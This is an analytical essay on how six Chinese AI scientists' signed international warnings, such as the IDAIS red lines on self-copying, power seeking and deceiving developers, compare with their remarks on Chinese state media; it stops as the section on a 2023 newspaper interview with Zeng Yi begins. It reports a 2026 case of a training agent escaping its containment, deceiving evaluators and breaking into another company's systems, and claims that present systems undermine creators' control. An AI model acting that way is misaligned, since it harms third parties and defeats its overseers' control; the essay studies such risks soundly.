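# What Chinese AI scientists sign internationally and what they tell Chinese audiences

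## Who the scientists are and how their words can be compared

China's best-known AI scientists speak about the dangers of AI to both international and Chinese audiences. Several of them have joined foreign colleagues in signing warnings that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Many of these warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023, at which Chinese and foreign scientists negotiate short consensus statements. At home, the same people give interviews, lectures and speeches in Chinese. A common view abroad is that these are tamer, with more about growth and about "security" in the sense of threats to the state. It is not settled whether what they say at home differs from what they sign internationally, or by how much, and the answer depends a good deal on how one compares the two.

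Zhang Ya-Qin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in March 2024. Its signatories wrote that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and they listed red lines, things no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval. A year later the Party-run newspaper Global Times asked him to name the greatest risk in AI at present. According to Chen, in *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, he answered "AI isolation" (AI隔离), meaning that the world's AI was breaking up into separate islands, with some countries using geopolitics to force the split. He added that people could overcome all the technical risks.

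The contrast between those two quotations is misleading, because in the same interview Zhang said that people should from now on take AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons.

### Six signatories

Zhang is one of six Chinese signatories of the Beijing red lines who are prominent enough in China for a comparison of what they sign internationally with what they tell Chinese audiences to be meaningful. The red lines are a convenient baseline because they are the only one of the first four IDAIS statements that all six signed, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

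Andrew Yao (姚期智) is the most eminent of the scientists. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2000 and left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* lists him as dean of both its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. President Xi Jinping praised his work in a personal letter, which the state news agency Xinhua publicised in *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). His commercial ties run mostly through former students. Graduates of his elite undergraduate programme, the "Yao Class", founded the AI company Megvii and the self-driving company Pony.ai, according to South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. An undated profile, The Org's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, also lists him as chief adviser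 to Pony.ai.

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) worked at Microsoft and was president of the search company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. NetEase's *重要嘉宾:清华大学张亚勤院士*, a conference biography, also lists his directorships at four technology companies and his foreign membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He and Yao started IDAIS with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and both Chinese founders signed its fifth statement in London in 2026, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports.

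Xue Lan (薛澜) is a policy scholar, so he is an expert on how governments should handle AI but a well-informed outsider on what future systems will be able to do. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and has advised the state for years. Murphy, in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, lists him among the 27 people the science ministry chose in 2017 to advise on AI plans. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also speaks about AI abroad, including in April 2026 at a public meeting in Washington chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) covers that meeting.

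Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and on ethics. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his statement to the UN Security Council that the risk of AI causing human extinction exists in both the short and the long term. His own list of appointments, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, includes the UN's advisory body on AI, the science ministry's AI governance committee and a national committee on research ethics. The entry closest to a commercial tie is a deputy chairmanship in an industry alliance.

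Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) and Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) have both chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. Zhang was its founding chairman. Huang, who is also a professor at Peking University, was chairman when the two men signed the red lines. BAAI co-hosted the meeting where they signed, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

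These posts affect how the six scientists' statements should be read. Sheehan (2024) argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that senior academics in China have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, because they fill the government's advisory bodies while company executives mostly stay out of public debate. An interview with Yao or Xue may therefore be aimed at officials as much as at the public. The access also comes with constraints. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. A scientist in such a post has a channel for a warning but also has something to lose by giving it in the wrong form.

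The six scientists also have professional ties to each other, so if several of them use the same phrase, they may have picked it up from one another. Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute, according to Tsinghua University's profile *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*. Zeng sits on the ministry committee that Xue has chaired, and two of the six ran BAAI.

### Which outlets reach Chinese audiences

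"Chinese media" covers outlets with very different readers and editors. State television for Chinese viewers, chiefly the broadcaster CCTV, has the widest reach. Official newspapers belong to Party bodies. People's Daily is the paper of the Central Committee, Global Times is its more combative sister paper, and Wenhui Daily comes from Shanghai. Editors who answer to the Party approve what appears on state television and in these newspapers, so a blunt warning there is good evidence that the authorities tolerate the message, and better evidence than the same warning in a lecture hall.

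The financial press has more room. Its readers are investors and managers, and its reporters tend to ask about products, markets and timetables. One example is 21st Century Business Herald, which Murphy calls a popular economic newspaper. Science platforms are websites and social-media accounts that publish lectures and long conversations with researchers. They reach a smaller, more technical public and give speakers time to explain how a system might get out of control.

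The broadcaster CGTN and the newspaper China Daily are state outlets, but they address foreigners, so an appearance there is not evidence of what Chinese audiences hear. Their content is easy to misclassify because it often sounds domestic. The South China Morning Post quotes Yao as once telling CGTN that China had missed the microelectronics revolution but could become an important player in AI and quantum technology. That interview was made for viewers abroad, so it doesn't show that he balances his signed warnings with a patriotic message to the Chinese public.

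Global Times has a Chinese and an English edition, so its name alone doesn't show which audience an interview was for. Zhang Ya-Qin's interview ran in Chinese. *From digital to embodied intelligence* (2026), a conversation with the AI strategist Gong Ke about China's contributions to the world, was for the English edition. Gong's institute then posted it on its own website under a Chinese summary, so the two audiences overlap a little.

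### What anquan means

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protecting against attackers and threats to the state). Sheehan writes that in discussions of AI, it can refer to extreme risks of the kind that worry foreign researchers, to a model's cybersecurity, or to keeping politically sensitive material out of its answers. A scientist who calls for more attention to AI anquan may be thinking of a runaway system, data leaks, or both.

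"Controllable" has the same problem. For years Party leaders asked for AI that was safe or secure, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks that, in context, those phrases were about national security and sovereign control over the technology, and had little to do with whether people could control the AI itself. Official wording has become more specific. The science ministry's expert committee wrote in 2021 that AI must always be under human control, and Xi adopted the idea in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and repeated it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

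Both senses still appear together. Xinhua's summary *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) combines, in one point, demands that AI be "secure and controllable" and always under human control with an appeal to other countries not to overstretch the concept of national security. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi also asked how people are to get along with thinking machines and, in the next question, how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions.

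The best way to tell what anquan means is to read the surrounding text. Sheehan does this with a July 2024 Party decision that called for oversight of AI anquan. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concludes that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public. But an official explainer of the decision covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, so the meaning remains partly uncertain. A similar rule works reasonably well for the scientists. A passage that mentions loss of control (失控), deception or self-copying concerns safety as the IDAIS signatories mean it, while one that mentions hackers or harmful content concerns something else. If anquan appears without any such context, it should count for neither side.

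Anquan is also half of a Party formula, coordinating development and security (统筹发展和安全), under which China is to pursue growth and anquan together. The formula can be used to support slowing AI development or speeding it up. Policy advisers like to quote an older Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and on that view building AI faster is a way of providing anquan. The balance between the two goals also shifts. Singer and colleagues note that the draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI was more restrictive, and that the final version put equal emphasis on both. The name of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in international AI safety work, puts development first in Chinese and safety first in English.

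A scientist who says that development and anquan must advance together is using the ordinary language of Chinese policy, much as a Western executive might promise "responsible innovation". We learn little from it about what the scientist fears. It is more useful to check whether the next sentences name a danger and a remedy or move on to another topic.

### Comparing signatures with interviews

What a scientist signs internationally and what they say at home can seem to differ in three ways. In a contradiction, the scientist makes two statements that nobody could sincerely believe together. In a difference of emphasis, both statements can be true, but they rank the dangers differently. In an omission, the scientist has signed a warning about a danger but doesn't mention that danger at home.

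Zhang Ya-Qin's statements don't contradict each other. Global Times asked him about the greatest risk at present, while the red lines concern what might happen within a lifetime. His remark that technical risks can be overcome is consistent with the Beijing statement, whose signatories also wrote that a concerted effort could keep AI within the red lines. They placed their hopes in coordination between countries, which AI isolation would damage. He still supported the warnings four months after the interview, when he signed another IDAIS statement in Shanghai.

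The remaining differences are in emphasis and in what is left out. The technical dangers Chen reports him listing are deepfakes, "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) and harmful information. Systems that copy themselves or deceive their makers do not appear in Chen's account.

That silence means less than it seems to, because the two kinds of text are written so differently. A consensus statement has one subject. Its participants spend days on the wording (three days in London, by Tsinghua University's account), and each of them then accepts or refuses the whole. A signature shows that a person found the text acceptable, but not that he would have chosen those words or that the danger is his main concern. Bargaining may have made the statement stronger than one signatory wanted and weaker than another did.

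In an interview, a journalist chooses the questions and an editor chooses which answers to print. The Global Times piece is mainly about robots, which Zhang expects may outnumber people in ten years. It then covers human-level AI and China's chance to lead a fourth industrial revolution, and briefly discusses risk near the end. An omission is informative only if the speaker had an occasion to raise the subject, such as a question about what could go wrong in the long run. Even then, he may have raised it and an editor may have cut the passage.

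Some pairs of texts can be compared more fairly. Scientists sometimes release personal remarks alongside a joint statement, as Zhang did in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* on the first IDAIS meeting. Such remarks are closer to an interview answer than the negotiated text is. The Chinese and English versions of one document also make a good pair, as do two interviews with the same person in the same year on the same question, when they exist.

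Any choice of pairs has a further limit, because people find these quotations by searching for particular words. Someone who searches for Yao's name with "loss of control" will find warnings, and someone who searches for Zhang's name with "industrial revolution" will find optimism. Old broadcasts often have no transcript, web pages disappear, and striking remarks get copied far more than dull ones. Examples gathered this way can establish that a scientist said a certain thing in a certain outlet on a certain day, and one clear example is enough to refute a claim such as "they never say this at home". But they cannot show how often a scientist says it. That would require collecting all of the person's public appearances over some period, at home and abroad, and counting.

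If a difference remains after all this, there are three possible explanations, and the explanation may differ among the six scientists. The first is censorship, in which editors or officials remove the warnings, or the scientists leave them out for fear of official consequences. The second is audience tailoring, in which a scientist has one set of views but stresses what matters most to each audience. The third is real disagreement, in which a scientist's domestic statements reflect his actual view and the signed text was a compromise that went further.

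## What they signed for an international audience

All five IDAIS statements mention the danger of AI systems escaping human control, but its prominence changed considerably between 2023 and 2026. The first two statements include it in a warning about existential risk, meaning a risk that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The fifth mentions it in half a sentence near the end of a long text on hackers and pathogens. Any comparison with what a scientist tells Chinese audiences therefore depends on which statement is used.

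### Existential and catastrophic risk

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that helped organise it, released the statement on 31 October, just before the AI Safety Summit in Britain.

The participants first warned that malicious users could easily get past the safety filters on frontier systems (the most advanced ones), and that those systems might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They then described a "serious risk" that future systems would escape human control altogether, and added that even systems that did what their designers wanted could destabilise existing institutions. They concluded, in the strongest sentence of the text, "we believe AI may pose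 an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

The participants wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, monitor large data centres, and require independent audits of frontier developers. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The participants also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund safety research in at least the same proportion.

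The Ditchley text doesn't specify the red lines. The Beijing statement of March 2024, which opens with the warning about existential risks "within our lifetimes", contains five of them. As set out by IDAIS, they are:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building new systems of similar or greater ability also counts.
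- **Power seeking.** No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
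- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines.

The other four lines depend on the deception line, because good test results on them mean very little if a system can fool its testers.

The signatories said developers should have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through thorough testing or mathematical proofs. They also proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on an international audit of whether its AI rules meet global standards. This is a demanding clause for a Chinese signatory to accept, because it would open China's regulation to outside inspection.

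In Venice in September 2024, the participants dropped the word "existential" and wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". I doubt readers would find this much milder.

The signatories admitted that nobody had yet developed the science to control such systems, and they called for three kinds of preparation. They wanted national safety authorities to agree on emergency plans, including model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires" that trigger a response. They wanted developers of models above a set capability to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. They also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research into verification, so that states can check developers'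 claims and eventually each other's. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. They asked states to keep safety work separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

### Deception in existing systems

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, focused more narrowly on AI systems that deceive the people who build them. The signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They were claiming that these systems can get around safeguards and also tend to do so when they have the chance. The claim about propensity is bolder, because a system may hardly ever do the harmful things it is capable of. The signatories backed it with examples and case studies, according to the AI safety organisation FAR.AI's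 page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that the earlier statements placed the risks largely in the future, and describes the new wording as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive signed the statement. The statement does change tense, but only for part of the danger, because the signatories still attributed escape from human control to "advanced future AI systems". They claimed that some present systems resist control, which is close to the behaviour the Beijing line on deception was meant to rule out.

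The signatories called for developers to be required to provide safety assurance, with rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They wanted countries to agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also called for research into systems that are "safe by design", so that developers don't have to add safeguards afterwards.

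### Cyberattacks and biological misuse

The London statement of April 2026 is mostly about what people will do with AI. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories forecast that non-state actors with minimal capacity, including individuals and criminal groups, would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They had in mind attacks that could shut down hospitals, water supplies or power grids.

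They based the forecast on what frontier systems could already do, including finding and exploiting weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They wrote that some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide. The forecast runs until April 2027, so it is much easier to check than a warning about the coming decades, and the signatories took a bigger risk of being proved wrong.

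On cyberattacks, the signatories mainly asked for agreed capability thresholds. Under a legal compact, and not just voluntary promises, developers would have to test any model above a threshold before release and might have to delay releasing it. The signatories thought delay especially important for open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and no one can recall them. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access and to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models.

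The signatories warned that AI might soon help far more people attempt biological attacks with mass casualties. They wanted developers to research ways to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models, and governments to require screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

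In the final paragraph, the signatories wrote that events in cyberspace should serve as a warning about biological risks and about later risks, including "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems".

Over two and a half years, the main theme moved from existential risk to deception and then to cyber and biological misuse. The latest text is therefore much closer to "security" in the ordinary sense of anquan. The London signatories wrote about national security and critical infrastructure, both familiar subjects in Chinese policy. If Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin warned Chinese viewers about AI-assisted hacking in 2026, he would be repeating the main point of a statement he had just signed. In the spring of 2024, the same warning would have covered only one of the five Beijing red lines and left out self-copying, power seeking and deception.

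The shift may only reflect the meetings' agendas, so it doesn't show that anyone stopped worrying about loss of control. The statements included misuse from the beginning, and each of the last two meetings had a set theme.

### Chinese officials as an audience

Two of the five meetings took place in China, and at both the participants presented their statement to Chinese officials. In Beijing, scientists spent the second day discussing existential risk with senior officials and company heads. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", although the organisers had an interest in describing the meeting as a success. In Shanghai, the participants presented their statement to senior officials and executives of Chinese technology companies.

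Shortly before the World AI Conference that same month, Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Chen told them that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", the Party formula with anquan translated as "safety". Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised risks such as loss of control, but neither meeting's official summary identifies the specific risks.

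*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's report on the Venice meeting, quotes Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference for policy. He was talking about a project he had co-founded, so this is weak evidence that the statements influenced policy, but better evidence that he wanted the Chinese government to read them.

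Other Chinese readers could find these warnings too. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the Venice statement on its website in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), though the two versions differ in some details. A specialist website reaches far fewer people than state television, but the scientists were clearly not keeping these warnings from the authorities at home.

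### Who signed which statement

The table covers the six scientists and includes a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025. A dash means the name is missing from the list IDAIS published with the statement. "Not confirmed" means the signature is uncertain and does not imply that the scientist refused to sign.

| | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 | Red lines call 2025 |
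|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | signed | signed | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | signed | signed | attended; signature not confirmed | signed | signed | signed |
| Xue Lan | – | signed | signed | signed | not confirmed | signed |
| Zeng Yi | signed | signed | signed | – | not confirmed | signed |
| Zhang Hongjiang | signed | signed | signed | – | not confirmed | not confirmed |
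| Huang Tiejun | – | signed | – | – | not confirmed | signed |

For London, Tsinghua University names only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the Chinese signatories.

It is unclear whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Venice statement. He helped convene the meeting and attended it, and both Futurism, a technology news site, and FAR.AI's page identify him as a signatory. But his name is not on IDAIS's own list, and FAR.AI's labels are unreliable, since they leave Yao out of the Shanghai signatories. Whether or not he signed, Zhang probably agreed with the statement, since he spoke warmly about the project at the meeting.

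Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. He attended and researchers from his laboratory signed, but IDAIS does not list him as a signatory. Days later, at the World AI Conference, he presented safety projects that included a risk framework with red lines for self-replication, strategic deception and cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI, so the missing signature does not show that he rejected the message.

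Chinese signatories of the Beijing red lines included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Fu Ying, who headed a centre for international security at Tsinghua, signed statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

### Other international statements

Before IDAIS existed, Zeng Yi signed two of the best-known warnings about AI, according to MIRI: the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023. The statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Zeng has since defended his signatures to Chinese audiences.

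More of the group signed the September 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call, launched during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, warned that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively and that meaningful human control would become harder in the coming years. It also mentioned engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations.

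Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng are among the prominent signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its *Individual Signatories* list also includes Huang; Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu); and Liang Zheng, the vice dean of Xue's institute. BAAI, Z.ai and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng is dean, signed as organisations.

Some of the six have also contributed to international scientific work on AI risk. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote a paper on AI risks that appeared ahead of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to a University of Oxford press release (2024). Co-authorship is a stronger commitment than signing an open letter, because academics normally answer for the arguments in their papers. Yao and Zhang are also among the experts named in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which shows that they contributed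 expertise but doesn't commit them to each finding.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 goes further than any of these. According to Turning Point USA, a conservative American campaign group, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". A signature from one of the six would be significant, because none of the IDAIS statements demands a ban on superintelligence as such. Without a confirmed signature, the statement is not evidence of their views either way.

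### What a signature shows about the signer

Signatures on these texts are public and list the signer's job title. Someone whose positions depend on official goodwill would not lightly sign a text on existential risk in Beijing the day before a meeting with senior officials, so the Chinese signatories probably did not expect serious trouble over it. But signing also has rewards, such as prestige abroad and regular contact with people like Hinton and Bengio, and the government may welcome scientists who make China look responsible.

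Repeated signatures are better evidence than a single one that a scientist thinks the risks are serious. Huang's only confirmed IDAIS signature is on the Beijing statement, from a meeting his academy co-hosted, and by itself it might have been little more than a host's courtesy. But he also signed the red lines call eighteen months later, when he had no hosting role. Yao signed all five IDAIS statements over two and a half years, and it is hard to believe he did so without thinking the risks were serious.

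A missing signature is much weaker evidence of a scientist's views than a signature, because people miss meetings for many reasons. Zeng's absence from the Shanghai list of July 2025 does not suggest a change of heart, since he signed the red lines call two months later.

Anyone who signed the one-sentence extinction statement endorsed that sentence, whereas a signer of the London statement may have doubts about several of its more than a dozen recommendations. The six who signed the red lines call can fairly be held to its text, including its warning about human rights, but not to the examples of possible red lines on its website. One example is a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, which would be striking for Chinese scientists to endorse. But Global Call for AI Red Lines cautions that the website's explanations may not capture every signatory's views, and that the campaign does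 not endorse any specific red lines.

In remarks released with the Ditchley statement, Zhang Ya-Qin called it "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao stressed that people should "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI". Neither remark mentions extinction or loss of control. Stuart Russell, by contrast, said in the same release that developers who could not demonstrate safety should not be allowed to build or deploy their systems. Press releases quote selectively, so this is limited evidence, but Zhang and Yao both sounded milder than their own joint statement even in English to an international audience. If they also sound mild in a Chinese interview, the Chinese audience may not be the reason.

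Zeng's 2023 speech to the UN Security Council, by contrast, included a blunter line than anything in the IDAIS statements he signed. MIRI quotes him as saying that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind".

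## What they say on state television and in official newspapers

State outlets carry warnings about loss of control, but some of the scientists give far more of them than others. Zeng Yi has been nearly as blunt with Chinese audiences as he was at the Security Council. In January 2026 he told readers of People's Daily that a hasty race to superintelligence could lead humanity into a danger from which it would never recover. In September CCTV quoted him at length on an AI agent that had broken out of its test environment. Andrew Yao has signed every IDAIS statement, but in the surviving text of his appearances on domestic state television he talks about theory, talent and China's progress, and mentions no danger.

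### Domestic television

Guests can speak at length on several CCTV programmes, including the interview shows 面对面 (*Face to Face*) and 对话 (*Dialogue*), the lecture show 开讲啦 and the current-affairs programme 新闻1+1 (*News 1+1*). Appearances on these programmes would be the best evidence of what these scientists tell a mass audience, but transcripts are scarce, and much of CCTV's output on AI is available online only as video with a short caption. The usable text covers only Yao and Zeng, and is not evidence of how the other four speak on domestic television or how often they appear there.

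Yao first appeared on an entertainment programme in August 2017, aged 71, when he joined the expert panel of 机智过人, a science contest on CCTV's main channel. Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, reported an interview he gave two days before the first broadcast. The State Council had just published a plan to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Yao said that to meet that goal, China would first have to deal with AI's lack of theory. He wanted companies and universities to work together on long-term research, so that China could own original technology and stop chasing other people's inventions. Kankanews reported nothing from him about risk, which is not surprising, since the first IDAIS meeting was still six years away.

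In another interview with Kankanews, apparently from 2020, Yao said that truly general AI was still very far away. Someone with that view has little reason to warn the public about losing control of such AI. By October 2023 he was willing to sign a text about an existential risk "in the coming decades", so he had probably changed his mind about the timing.

Yao's most important appearance for comparison was in July 2026, three months after he signed the London statement. A CCTV presenter interviewed him at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and CCTV Finance posted a summary, *姚期智：中国AI产业领跑全球姚期智院士说AI将彻底改变科研* (2026). Yao said that China's AI industry had progressed very fast and was in the world's front ranks. (CCTV changed this to "leads the world" in the headline.) He expected AI to upend the work of research scientists within two or three years, and said that future competition would be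 between people working with AI tools. The summary contains no warning. The financial outlet Yicai published nearly the same words in *姚期智：中国AI产业领跑全球，AI将彻底改变科研* (2026) and credited CCTV, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The post doesn't mention risk, but a few lines from an exclusive interview are poor evidence of what Yao left out. The presenter may not have asked about risk, or the person who wrote the post may have preferred the good news. His forecast shows that he no longer thinks powerful AI is far off. Yao has signed more IDAIS statements than any of the other five except perhaps Zhang Ya-Qin, and the gap between what he signs and what he says on television seems the widest, but that impression comes from one short post.

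The post also matched the rest of CCTV's output that week. CCTV News' *视频丨2026世界人工智能大会即将启幕 一起聊会儿AI* (2026), a special published two days before the conference, lists clips including a tour of the venue, a beginner's explanation of AI, an interview on personalised learning and a report on the secrets of Shanghai's AI growth. Earlier in the year, the state broadcaster's video platform had streamed a conversation with the investor Kai-Fu Lee. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026) summarises their discussion about using teams of AI agents in companies.

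CCTV reporters asked young researchers about risk in a series of interviews. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CCTV News Interview Series丨"When AI Meets Youth"* (2026) reproduces some of them. One reporter asked which "bottom line" AI development most needed to uphold, and a research assistant answered that technology must not replace human beings. Another assistant brought up AI agents that execute commands nobody expected, and asked how much authority people should grant them. This aired on CCTV just before the conference opened, so the control of agents was hardly a taboo subject.

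Two months later, the risk of losing control of AI was the main story. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training in cybersecurity escaped the environment meant to contain it, deceived its evaluators and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without human instruction. On 21 September a UN scientific panel published a brief on the incident whose title referred to the risk of losing human control. CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a long report on the broadcaster's news app, covered how countries could jointly keep AI within limits. It quoted Zeng, whom it identified as a professor at Renmin University, eight or nine times.

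Zeng explained the break-in by saying that people sometimes use immoral methods to solve problems, and that AI systems learn from the many examples on the internet. Nobody had effectively taught the agent that such methods were off limits. He said it meant no harm, but the way it solved the problem was unacceptable, and he called this "the real risk" of AI. He added that an agent looking for an answer might get into a private computer or phone for the same reason.

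He thought that people could still keep AI under control if they prevented risks before they appeared, but that the present rules were inadequate. In his view, companies could not be left to regulate themselves, because they didn't fully understand the newest risks either. He wanted neutral bodies between government and industry to test their systems, and he wanted every agent to have its own identity so that investigators could trace which agents had taken part in an incident. He also wanted the United States and China to set up a channel on AI risk that went beyond their trade talks.

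Most of this repeats what he had signed. The Ditchley statement asked for independent audits, and the Beijing red lines cover deception and autonomous cyberattacks. Another guest, Xiao Qian, vice dean of Xue Lan's institute, complained that safety may receive less than 10 per cent of total investment in AI. The Ditchley signatories had asked leading developers for at least a third of their AI research budgets. CCTV also paraphrased IDAIS co-founder Yoshua Bengio as warning that loss of control was moving from theory to reality.

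Zeng did not mention extinction in the quoted remarks. At a forum in Beijing in July, however, he had said that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct had always existed, according to Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

The September report was easy for CCTV to run because the company at fault was American. Zeng said the failures included the policies of the government of the country where the events happened. A similar report about a Chinese company's agent would be a much harder test of what the broadcaster allows. But the guests did not treat the danger as purely American. They also discussed China's new AI safety framework, published on 14 September, which has a section on AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own and requires human approval for key decisions.

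On the same day, CCTV's website published a somewhat reassuring clip, which Yangcheng Evening News reposted in *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* (2026). In it, an unnamed expert said that an AI system that launches an attack on its own is pursuing a goal and has not become self-aware. This answers the science-fiction fear of a self-aware machine, but an AI system could still launch an attack on its own. Zeng had said much the same.

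### Broadcasts for foreigners

If the scientists saved their worries for foreign viewers, they would often voice them on CGTN, and Zhang Ya-Qin's appearance there fits that pattern. In *AI safety and responsibility above all else*, a CGTN clip of under two minutes from 2023, he told an international audience that nations need to put AI safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances. He did not rank safety that highly when he spoke to Global Times two years later.

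Yao does not fit this pattern. In CGTN's *Exclusive interview with Turing Award laureate Chi-Chih Yao* (2023), recorded at the World AI Conference about three months before he signed the Ditchley statement, he said that the next step after large language models was "embodied AGI", meaning human-level AI in a machine with a body. He also said that American limits on chip exports would not hold back China's computing hardware. Neither CGTN's summary nor the 2026 CCTV summary mentions any danger. Zhang Hongjiang's appearance on a CGTN talk show in 2018 was similar. He discussed jobs, the shortage of talent and opportunities for start-ups, according to *Talent Shortage in the AI Sector is a Global Challenge* (2018), an account by his investment firm, Source Code Capital.

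CGTN's reporters asked Zeng about safety directly, introducing a March 2024 interview with the question "Is AI safe?" (CGTN, 2024). *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (CAS Institute of Automation, 2019) records that he also went on the channel in 2019 to discuss China's new principles for governing AI. The scientists seem to discuss their usual subjects on both state channels.

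### Zeng Yi on the pause letter

Newspapers give a much fuller record, because they often print the questions. On 12 May 2023 the Shanghai paper Wenhui Daily devoted a full page to the dangers of generative AI. The page included an interview with Zeng, *对话曾毅* (2023), by the reporter Shen Qiusha. Six weeks earlier Zeng had signed the open letter that called on developers to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

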